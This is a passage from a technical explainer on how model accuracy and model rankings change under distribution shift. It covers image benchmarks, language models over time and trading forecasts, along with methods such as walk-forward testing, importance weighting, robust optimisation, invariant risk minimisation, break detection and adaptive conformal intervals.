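| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
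| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |

The changes at the top mean little, because each new score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop. Chance could explain only about one point, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 photographs. Years of tuning on the original test set might have inflated the old scores, but this should have affected the newest models most, and those generally lost fewer points than older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original photographs went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The remaining cause was a change in the photographs themselves. When the researchers kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level. So a very small change in the photographs caused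 most of the drop. Although the researchers had carefully followed the documented procedure, the best model of 2018 did about as well on their new test as the leading models of five years earlier had done on the original.

The best models lost fewer points of accuracy partly because they made few errors to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of an older method less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Whether better models are also more robust therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by points lost or by the proportional increase in errors, but the ranking of models by accuracy is the same on any scale.

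### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in many other kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on cases like its training data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted cases on the vertical axis. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the function Z⁻¹ from the backtest formulas, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into 3. On this scale, an increase from 97.7% to 99.9% is as large as one from 50% to 84.1%.

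The points often lay close to a straight line when the axes were stretched. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects with altered lighting and textures | 0.975 |
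| Wild animals at new camera sites, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wild animals at new camera sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

Where a line fitted the results well, old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training a model longer, adding more training data of the same kind or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it.

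Such a line can predict scores as well as rankings. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), fitted one to 50 ImageNet models:

Z⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.946 × Z⁻¹(original accuracy) − 0.309.

This gives 43.9% for AlexNet and 66.7% for ResNet-152, compared with the 44.0% and 67.0% that Recht and colleagues measured. For all five models in the earlier table, the result is within half a point of the measured figure.

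Nothing in Ben-David's bound requires a line, so Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which one must appear. Each case is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 equally often. Cases with label y are normally distributed around yμ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If u is its list of weights, scaled to length 1, then u·x has mean u·μ and standard deviation σ for cases labelled +1, which gives

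Z⁻¹(accuracy) = u·μ / σ.

Now suppose that the data shift, so that μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

Z⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Z⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(u·Δ) / (γσ).

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The size of u·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d is 100,000, so the last term nearly vanishes. All the linear classifiers then lie on one line with slope α/γ. If the shift shrinks μ to 70% of its length and leaves σ unchanged, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

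The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the particular classifiers, and that the random spread of the data keeps its shape even if its size changes. Miller and colleagues tested the second assumption by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 0.93 when noise of similar strength had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. The shape of the spread clearly matters, but the model is incomplete because it predicts a line with no constant term, and the line for ImageNet has one of −0.309.

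The ranking is also most reliable among models that learned from the same data. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, whose ten kinds of object also appear in ImageNet. These classifiers lost less accuracy on the replicated CIFAR-10 photographs than the usual line predicts. Someone who used only the original test to choose between one of them and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 could therefore pick the one that does worse on the new photographs.

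Testing models on artificially distorted photographs may not show which will do best on new ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Models that were robust to artificial distortions often had little or no advantage when the photographs differed for natural reasons.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

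Fitting an accuracy line normally requires labels for the new cases, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues found that neural networks offer a way around this. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Run a set of networks on old and new cases, and record how often each pair gives the same answer on each.
2. Plot the pairs' agreement on new cases against their agreement on old ones, with both axes stretched as before, and fit a line.
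3. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and constant to convert each network's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

The method works because the agreement line and the accuracy line are usually almost the same. For CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and a constant of −0.239, and the accuracy line has 0.834 and −0.228. For a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs, the agreement line gives an estimated accuracy of 81% in fog, and the accuracy line gives 80%.

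Baek and colleagues say that a refined version of the method has an average error of at most 2 points where the agreement line holds. Their results mostly support this, although the error was 3.9 points on one replication of CIFAR-10. The error was about 5 points on the animal photographs and on Camelyon17, where models must detect breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital absent from their training data. On both datasets the agreement points were scattered too, so a user would have known not to rely on the estimate. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy.

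Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. For other methods, such as random forests, accuracy followed the same line as for neural networks but agreement did not. The match is not guaranteed for neural networks either, since agreement contains no information about λ. If all the labels flipped, the networks would agree as often as before, and the method would show no loss of accuracy.

### When better on old data means worse on new data

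Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the Camelyon17 hospitals used in training ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. This looks like underspecification, in which the old score does not help predict the new one. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), found that models with higher scores on the old data sometimes do worse on new data.

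Suppose that in old photographs the background identifies a bird's species 95% of the time, and its shape does so 85% of the time. In new photographs, the backgrounds are swapped between species. A model that relies on background gets 95% of the old photographs right but only 5% of the new ones, while a model that relies on shape gets 85% of both right. Models that combine the two cues fall between these extremes, so models that score better on old photographs tend to score worse on new ones.

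Teney and colleagues started with ten neural networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in accuracy at the familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers also used a training method designed to produce more varied models. With these models included, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar hospitals and then fell.

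Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. The ten networks differed greatly in how well they did at the new hospital, which hid the trend within each one. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten together, using only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band with no visible trend. Many studies also keep only the model with the best score on familiar data, so they can't discover whether a discarded model would have done better elsewhere.

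Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships in four of five further datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, is artificial, and its designers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds. Another, WildTime-arXiv, is closer to ordinary use: models sort scientific papers from different periods by subject. The researchers were looking for exceptions, so four out of five isn't an estimate of how common exceptions are, which they acknowledge is hard to judge.

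*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can reverse the relationship between accuracy on past data and accuracy on new data. The relevant features point to the correct labels, so a model trained until it fits every example has to use irrelevant features to memorise the wrong ones. This may do little harm on cases similar to the training data, but it makes the model sensitive to changes in those irrelevant features.

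The harm grows quickly with the number of irrelevant features. Suppose a classifier gives each one a weight of 0.1, and that in new data each feature moves against its weight by 0.5 on average, independently and with a standard deviation of 1. With m such features, the classifier's score falls by 0.05m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1√m. If it used to get a case right by a margin of 1, it now gets that case wrong about 6% of the time with 10 irrelevant features and 94% of the time with 40. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind.

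They also trained more than 400 neural networks on satellite images in which the region helped to predict the label, then tested them on images without that artificial link. The outcome depended on the labels and on how far training went:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relationship between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | Complete | Positive |
| Random errors added | Complete | Negative |
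| Random errors added | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker |

So wrong labels reversed the ranking only when the networks memorised them. In a simulation with 20% wrong labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar cases but lowered it on shifted ones, because the classifier had more errors to memorise and used more irrelevant features to memorise them. The satellite experiment used a label error rate of 50%, far higher than most developers would tolerate. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relationship between accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy on shifted ones stayed positive at low error rates and became negative only at higher ones.

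### What decides between the patterns

Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends mainly on the size of the shift. With a mild shift, the models that were better on the old data stay better. As the shift grows, accuracy on the old data stops being informative, then becomes misleading, and finally no model does well on the new data. They call this ordering informal. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of noise that Miller and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 photographs had similar strength but gave very different values of R².

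The direction of the shift also matters. In Miller and colleagues' model, the shift is unrelated to the features that any classifier uses, so it lowers all their accuracies in a regular way. In the swapped-background example, it reverses the feature that gave some models their advantage. Sanyal and colleagues varied the direction in their simulation with wrong labels. The inverse relationship was strongest when the shift directly opposed the classifier's weights and gradually became positive as the shift approached a right angle to them.

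A ranking of models should carry over to new data when the features that put one model ahead on old data are still useful. A model that is ahead because it recognises shapes better will probably stay ahead in a new city, but one that is ahead because it recognises a particular hospital's staining method may not stay ahead at another hospital. Accuracy on old data doesn't show which kind of advantage a model has.

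Past rankings are also less reliable when the candidates are close in accuracy. Some of the plots cover models from about 10% to 98% accuracy, and a strong correlation over such a wide range still allows many reversals between models with similar scores. Developers usually have to choose among a few models near the top. The ImageNet results give good reason to prefer ResNet-152 to AlexNet, which scores 22 points lower, but almost no reason to prefer PNASNet to NASNet.

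### Old and recent scores for language models

For language models, the relevant shift is often the passage of time. Thomas and colleagues tested 13 openly available models on 12 datasets with dated cases, such as patents, court decisions and medical papers. They ran six of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. They predicted each version's score for each year or month using only its scores from earlier periods. The table shows the average error of these predictions in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a general-purpose forecasting model trained on many other time series.

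| Prediction based on | Yearly error | Monthly error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest period only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest year cut the error by about a third compared with averaging every earlier year, as an ordinary benchmark score roughly does. Thomas and colleagues counted a choice as bad if the selected model scored more than two points below the best one available. Choosing by the latest year's score or by Chronos-2's forecast roughly halved the number of bad choices.

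With monthly scores, using only the latest month still predicted scores better than the full average did, but it was slightly worse at choosing the best model. Thomas and colleagues traced this to errors that all the models shared. If one month's questions are unusually hard, every score falls, and the latest scores help predict that next month's will be low too. But a fall that affects all models equally doesn't change which is best. After they removed the shared part of the errors, the latest month's advantage over the full average shrank from 20% to 3%. With yearly scores, the latest year's advantage shrank only from 35% to 26%.

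A single month's score is probably also too noisy to separate similar models. Exponential smoothing and Chronos-2 reduce this noise by also using older scores, and Chronos-2 improved both monthly and yearly choices. Economic forecasters face the same trade-off after a location shift.

Averaging failed worst on WildTime-arXiv, the set of scientific papers that Teney and colleagues had also used. For each of the 11 years tested, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had the best average over all earlier years, but Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using extended reasoning, did best in ten of them. Llama had been ahead on the oldest papers, and those years kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it.

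These tests replay the past with recent models, many of which had probably trained on text from the years in question. Part of each trend could therefore come from how well the training data covered different years. Thomas and colleagues partly addressed this using published scores for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, the set of dated programming problems. Predicting from the latest month alone cut the error by 45% compared with predicting from the full average. The reduction was still 39% when both the predicted scores and the scores used to predict them came only from months after each model's training cutoff. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the benefit, although Thomas and colleagues did not repeat the test of model selection on this dataset.

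How quickly a ranking goes out of date depends on the field. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained small language models either on all web text up to a given year or on only the last five years of it, then compared how well they predicted the next year's text. The model that did better on the latest yearly test also did better on the next year's text in 97% of cases. With five-year-old test data, the figure for general web text fell to 51%, about chance. For medical and scientific papers, old tests were almost as accurate as new ones at picking the better model.

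## Which tests and methods help when conditions change

A model's score on old data doesn't show how soon that score will go out of date. Researchers can learn more by testing models on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as data from later years, other hospitals or invented crises. They have also developed training and forecasting methods meant to lose less accuracy when the data change, but so far many of these have helped less than their designers hoped.

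### Splitting the data by time

In a walk-forward test, a researcher trains a model on data up to a certain date, tests it on the following month or year, then moves the date forward and repeats. If the model forecasts several days ahead, she also needs a gap between the training and test data, because the outcomes for nearby days overlap. For example, 20-day returns starting today and tomorrow share 19 of their 20 days, which gives them a correlation of 0.95 if daily returns are independent. If she picks test days at random, nearly all of them have neighbours in the training data with almost the same outcome. Splitting the data by date removes most of this overlap, and a gap of 20 trading days removes the rest.

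*Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, a December 2026 EconoTimes article, describes tests in which Everesteer asked AI agents to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. When validation used randomly chosen days, scores were more than 0.2 above the results on private test data in 26 of 28 runs. When validation days were in chronological order, the median score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private result. Under instructions that also required a gap, no run scored more than 0.049 above its private result.

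A chronological split doesn't catch leaks within a single day, such as buying at the opening price with information from the whole day. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a direct check for leaks that replaces every price and headline after a chosen cut day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded replies. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, the backtest was using information from the future. But a leak that lasts only one evening shows up only if the cut falls on a day when the agent made a decision. For an agent that decides every fifth day, three random cuts have a 51% chance (0.8³) of all missing such a leak.

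Testing on a later year can reveal losses that an ordinary holdout misses. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI coding agents tried to improve a program that makes predictions about airline flights. They tuned it on flights from 2006 and were scored on other flights from that year. The researchers then retrained all 464 programs as before and applied them to a million flights from 2007. Only a third of the agents' improvement over the original program survived. The original program scored slightly higher on the 2007 flights (0.7175, up from 0.7148), so the later flights weren't simply harder to predict. The researchers did not test why the improvement shrank.

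A walk-forward test covers only the changes that occurred in the data. Like any holdout, it also loses its value if the researcher keeps adjusting the model to the results.

### Holding out whole environments

Data often come from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or camera sites. A random split puts cases from every hospital into both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising each hospital's equipment. To detect this, researchers train on all but one hospital, test on the one left out, and repeat for each hospital.

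A large number of patients can't make up for a small number of hospitals. Suppose a developer tests a model at five randomly chosen hospitals and it works at all of them. The exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the share of hospitals where it would fail. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a failure, and adding patients from the first five would not lower it. Financial researchers can hold out countries, or periods such as recessions, but a few decades of data contain only a handful of recessions.

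### Stress scenarios and synthetic histories

A stress scenario tests performance under conditions that are rare or absent in the data, such as a market crash. Researchers can also build scenarios in which other traders behave badly. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues) tests AI agents in simulated cryptocurrency markets with increasing levels of manipulation, and scores them only on trading performance, such as returns and the Sharpe ratio.

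These tests can show that a strategy fails in a certain situation, but not how likely that situation is. Any fund that owns shares will fail if the imagined crash is big enough, so testers can't expect a strategy to pass every test and have to decide which scenarios are plausible.

One way to make a synthetic history is to cut real returns into blocks of, say, 20 days and join randomly chosen blocks together. Running a backtest on thousands of these histories shows how much the result depended on the order of events. But no day in them is worse than the worst real day. Researchers can generate more extreme days from an equation, though the results then depend on whether the equation is realistic. The main advantage of using an equation is that researchers know the true process, so they can calculate P, the true expected performance, which nobody observes in real data.

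### Tests on new outcomes

Prospective tests are slow because they use outcomes that don't exist yet, so developers often test in stages. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that the firm did most of its development on questions with known answers, and treats live tournaments as the test that counts. Its agent then ranked first of 163 in a Metaculus tournament. Leaked answers could have misled the firm during development, but they could not have raised the agent's live score. However, finishing first in such a large field probably took luck as well as skill.

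*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) uses more stages to test general-purpose forecasting models on futures contracts for US share indices. The researchers froze their plan on 2 November 2026 and kept a digital fingerprint of every later amendment. They made all their development choices on data from 2023 and 2024, then used a separate "blind" period and a final holdout. The final holdout begins after every model was released, so none could have trained on it. However, most of its prices must already have existed when the researchers froze the plan, because the paper appeared the same month. The design therefore still depends on what they already knew. They had used some of the same price data in other trading work, though never with these models.

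A strictly prospective trading test takes years, and the market may have changed again by the time it ends. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1.0, the expected measured ratio is two standard errors above zero only after about four years.

### Reweighting past cases

If a researcher knows how the mixture of cases will change, she can give more weight to the past cases that will become more common. In importance weighting, each case with input x receives the weight

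w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's past patients were over 80, and that 60% of its future patients will be. Each older patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6, and each younger one gets 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If a model is right about 70% of the older patients and 95% of the younger ones, its unweighted accuracy is 92.5%. Its weighted accuracy is 80%, which is the accuracy the clinic should expect with its future patients.

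The cost is a loss of precision, because the result depends mostly on a few heavily weighted cases. A weighted sample is worth about

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

equally weighted cases. For 1,000 patients the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,778, so the sample is worth about 265. The table shows how quickly this falls if the condition was rarer in the past.

| Share of past cases with the condition | Share of future cases | Value of 1,000 past cases |
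|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 60% | 700 |
| 10% | 60% | 265 |
| 1% | 60% | 28 |
| 0% | 60% | No valid weights |

Weighting can't help with a condition that never occurred in the past data, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If older patients now respond differently to the same treatment, the weighted score will be wrong too.

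Weighting is less reliable for training neural networks than for estimating their accuracy. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect a network early in training but matter less as training continues. Once a network fits every training case, it has almost no errors left for the weights to emphasise.

### Preparing for the worst case

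If nobody knows how the mixture will change, a developer can prepare for a range of possibilities. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model parameters θ that do best under the least favourable distribution in a set U:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all distributions Q in U, of the average loss(θ; z) for cases z drawn from Q.

U might contain every mixture of some known groups, or every distribution within a certain distance of the past data. The choice of U can affect which model ranks higher. Suppose that 10% of past cases were of a rare kind and that two models have the following error rates.

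| | Common cases | Rare cases | 10% rare | 20% rare | 60% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 12% | 15% | 12.3% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

Model A has the lower worst-case error (10.0%) if U allows up to 20% rare cases, but model B has the lower one (13.8%) if U allows up to 60%. The choice switches from A to B at about 32%. A developer who picks model B as a precaution will get 4.8 more errors per hundred cases than with model A if the mixture stays the same. Choosing U therefore means forecasting how far conditions could change.

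Robust training has worked well in some experiments where the developers knew the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks. But they also had to limit how closely the networks fitted the training data. A network with almost no training error overall also has almost none in the worst group, so robust training has little error left to reduce.

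The same trade-off occurs in trading. A market maker continually offers to buy a share slightly below its current price and to sell it slightly above, and earns the difference when both trades go through. The main danger is holding a large stock of shares when the price falls. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, distinguish two settings of a robust market-making program. One sets how many possible futures the program allows for (the size of U), and the other sets how cautiously it responds to the bad ones. In both simulations and real market data, the degree of caution affected the program's behaviour much more than the number of futures did.

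Robust settings improved results in markets with plenty of trading, but too much caution could reduce profits in quiet markets. One likely reason is that a cautious program may quote prices further from the current one, and so trade less. In a hypothetical busy market, moving each price from 1 cent away to 2 cents might cut trading from 1,000 shares to 600, raising income from $10 to $12. In a quiet market, the same change might cut trading from 50 shares to 10, lowering income from 50 cents to 20. The best level of caution may therefore depend on the market.

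### Relations that hold in every environment

Importance weighting and robust optimisation still let a model use any feature that predicts well on the chosen mixture. Invariant risk minimisation instead looks for features whose relationship to the answer is the same everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the method with coloured digits. A model had to say whether each digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model that recognised every shape perfectly would match only 75% of them. In the training data, they also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label more than 75% of the time.

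| Environment | Labels predicted by colour | Labels predicted by shape |
|---|---|---|
| First training set | 90% | 75% |
| Second training set | 80% | 75% |
| Test set | 10% | 75% |

Ordinary training pools the two training sets and relies heavily on colour, because it is right 85% of the time overall. But the two sets contain a warning. A forecaster who sees only the colour should be 90% confident in the first set and 80% confident in the second, so no single rule is best in both. One who sees only the shape should be 75% confident in each. Write Φ for the features that a model extracts, w for the classifier that uses them, and R_e for the average loss in environment e. The method then solves

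minimise the sum of R_e(w, Φ) over all e, where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every e separately.

In practice, developers replace this strict condition with a penalty that grows as w moves away from the best classifier in each environment. Accuracy on the test set was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with the new method.

The method's success depends on how much the training environments differ. If colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both sets, nothing in the data would have led the method to favour shape. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a simple linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more environments than unreliable features. A medical image may have thousands of unreliable features, but few studies have data from more than a dozen hospitals.

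### DomainBed, WILDS and Wild-Time

Researchers usually introduce a new method by showing that it beats ordinary training on a few datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that some of these gains came from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they compared 14 methods on seven image datasets, using the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts for each. With their benchmark, DomainBed, they trained models on several environments and tested them on another. Average accuracy across the seven datasets was 66.6% for ordinary training, 65.4% for invariant risk minimisation and 64.8% for robust optimisation over known groups. The best method, which makes the features of different environments statistically similar, reached 67.5%, only 0.9 points above ordinary training.

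How the researchers tuned each method mattered more than which method they used. On coloured digits, when they chose settings using validation data from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. When they used data from the test environment instead, the scores rose to 67.7% and 57.8%. So invariant risk minimisation can find the stable feature, but a developer who hasn't seen the new environment has no good way to tell which settings will do so, because the usual validation score is higher for settings that rely on colour.

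Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with several of these methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shifts arise from real use. They found similar results, with one important exception.

| Task | Ordinary training | Robust optimisation over groups | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3% | 68.4% | 64.2% |
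| Identifying animals at new camera sites (F1 score) | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Detecting toxic comments (accuracy on the worst group) | 56.0% | 70.0% | 66.3% |

The F1 score combines how many animals of each species a model finds with how often its identifications are right. On the tumour task, results varied so much between repeated runs that the differences between methods may be due to chance. Robust optimisation was clearly better on the comments, which are grouped by the religions, races and other identities they mention. The developers knew which groups might suffer and had training examples of each. A new hospital is a different problem because the training data contain no examples from it.

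In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested 13 methods on five datasets with changes over time, including news articles, hospital records and yearbook photographs. Performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period, and none of the methods reliably closed the gap. These three comparisons cover methods that developers use before running a model on the new data. More recent work, especially in finance, studies what developers can do afterwards, as outcomes begin to arrive.

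### Detecting a break

A standard way to notice that a model has stopped working is to keep a running total of how far its performance falls short. One version, the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), is

C(t) = max{0, C(t − 1) + μ − x(t) − κ}.

Here x(t) is the latest performance, μ is the normal average and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The user raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. If μ is 0.10, κ is 0.05 and performance drops to zero, C rises by 0.05 each period and passes a threshold of 0.20 in the fifth. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

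This method has to wait for outcomes. A model that forecasts 20-day returns may have been failing for a month before anyone can measure it. It would be quicker to use signs available immediately, such as how uncertain the model is about its latest predictions. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a limit on how well this can work. Suppose that a fixed formula assigns each case an uncertainty score based on its inputs. Any detector that uses only these scores to tell old conditions from new ones satisfies

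balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates under old and new conditions, and random guessing would score 50%. δ measures how much the distribution of inputs has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. In a pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs doesn't change, so δ is 0. The uncertainty scores then have the same distribution as before, so no detector that uses them alone can do better than 50%.

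Sanderink tested this with photographs, measuring the chance that a detector gives a stronger warning for a randomly chosen bad batch than for a good one. A score of 0.5 means the warnings carry no information. Average uncertainty over 10,000 photographs scored 0.955 when distortions had changed the images, but exactly 0.500 when only the labels had changed.

In practice, it matters which kind of change occurs in markets. Sanderink tested a model that ranks up to 100 US shares with a connection to AI, using a walk-forward test with a 90-day gap. The median rank correlation between its 20-day forecasts and actual returns was 0.091 up to 2023 but 0.017 in the final 14 months. In most of Everesteer's runs, random validation days caused inflation more than twice as large as the earlier figure. A second model predicted, with some success, which shares the first would misrank. But the average of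 its estimates across all shares scored only about 0.55 at identifying bad days over the full sample, and a common measure of expected market volatility did no better. The average scored 0.75 in early 2024, when the inputs had changed too, though this result covers only 84 days.

Sanderink detected breaks better by comparing each ranking with the returns after five days instead of waiting for the full 20-day outcome. Feeding these early results into a CUSUM scored 0.796, compared with 0.714 for monitoring full outcomes. At a threshold that produced false alarms about 10% of the time, the faster method detected only 10 of the 21 breaks that came without an earlier warning from the inputs. The slower method detected 5. When both detected a break, the faster method typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

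Detecting bad periods did not make the strategy more profitable. In the simulations, a rule based on full outcomes closed all positions on the 47% of days when recent rankings had been poor. This lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.93 and left the largest loss in the worst months of 2024 at 7.4%. Two further risk controls reduced that loss to 6.7% and the ratio to 1.88. Sanderink writes that the rule identified bad days with 80% precision, but the other figures fit only if 80% of the days on which the strategy traded were good. About 66% of all days were good, so roughly half of the days on which it did not trade must also have been good.

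### Intervals that widen after misses

Another approach doesn't require anyone to decide whether a break has occurred. Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around each forecast based on the size of past errors. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 2 points, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 2 points, and it should miss about 10% of the time. After a change it may miss much more often. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by adjusting the interval after every outcome:

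α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

α is the target miss rate and α(t) is the rate that the forecaster uses to set the interval at step t. The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The table follows three steps with α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, assuming that past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

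| Step | α(t) | Interval | Result | α(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.64 | Miss | 0.100 + 0.05(0.10 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±1.92 | Miss | 0.055 + 0.05(0.10 − 1) = 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±2.58 | Hit | 0.010 + 0.05(0.10 − 0) = 0.015 |

Each miss widens the interval a lot and each hit narrows it a little. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T + 1)) / (γT).

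α(t) can't go far below 0, because the interval then covers every possible value and can't miss, and it can't go far above 1, because the interval is then empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows. With these settings, the average miss rate over 1,000 steps must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, however the data change.

This is one of the few guarantees that hold under any kind of shift, but it applies only to the average. A forecaster who gave an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also miss 10% of the time. Average coverage can hide large differences between cases. In Sanderink's share-ranking data, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90% of outcomes overall, but coverage differed by 22 points between the most and least uncertain thirds of forecasts. Scaling each interval by the forecast's estimated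 uncertainty reduced the difference to 4.4 points. But well-calibrated intervals don't make the forecasts themselves better, and none of eight ways of using uncertainty estimates to adjust the trades reliably improved returns.

### How much history to use

After a break, the obvious remedy is to discard the older data. In *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts*, Bulut (2026) tested how much harm old data can do. He simulated pairs of 256-return histories. Both histories in a pair had the same recent returns and the same distribution for the next return, but in one of them the older returns followed the opposite pattern to the recent ones. For example, if a rise now tended to be followed by another rise, it had earlier tended to be followed by a fall. Any difference between the two forecasts therefore had to come from the older data.

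Bulut gave these histories to five general-purpose forecasting models and compared their expected errors with those of a forecast that was always zero. When the pattern was fairly strong, the conflicting history made every model less likely to beat the zero forecast, in both directions of change and in all three kinds of simulated market. With volatility like that of US shares, the models beat the zero forecast on 80% to 96% of stable histories. With conflicting histories, nine of ten average results were worse than the zero forecast. A simple statistical model that used only the latest 65 returns beat the zero forecast on more than 99% of histories 64 steps after the change. After only 16 steps, most of its data still came from before the change, and on average it did worse than the zero forecast.

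When Bulut tested the same five models on real returns, shorter histories made every model less accurate, contrary to what the preceding results suggest. The test covered 56 assets from January 2025 to September 2026, and the models used either the last 256 daily returns or only the last 64. Using only 64 increased each model's average error by 0.018 to 0.046 percentage points. Always forecasting zero had an average error of 1.548 percentage points, lower than any model's with either history.

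A simpler problem helps to explain why old data can be worth keeping. Suppose someone estimates the average of a series from its last 64 values, or from 256 values of which the older 192 had a different average. If the values are independent with standard deviation σ and the average moved by Δ, the expected squared errors are

short history: σ²/64; long history: σ²/256 + (0.75Δ)².

The long history is better unless Δ is more than about 0.14σ. For a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, that is a change of 0.14 percentage points in the average daily return, or about 36 points a year. Few shares' expected returns change that much, so the extra noise in a short history usually causes more error than the outdated values do. In Bulut's simulations, the old pattern was strong and exactly opposite to the new one, so the old data did much more harm.

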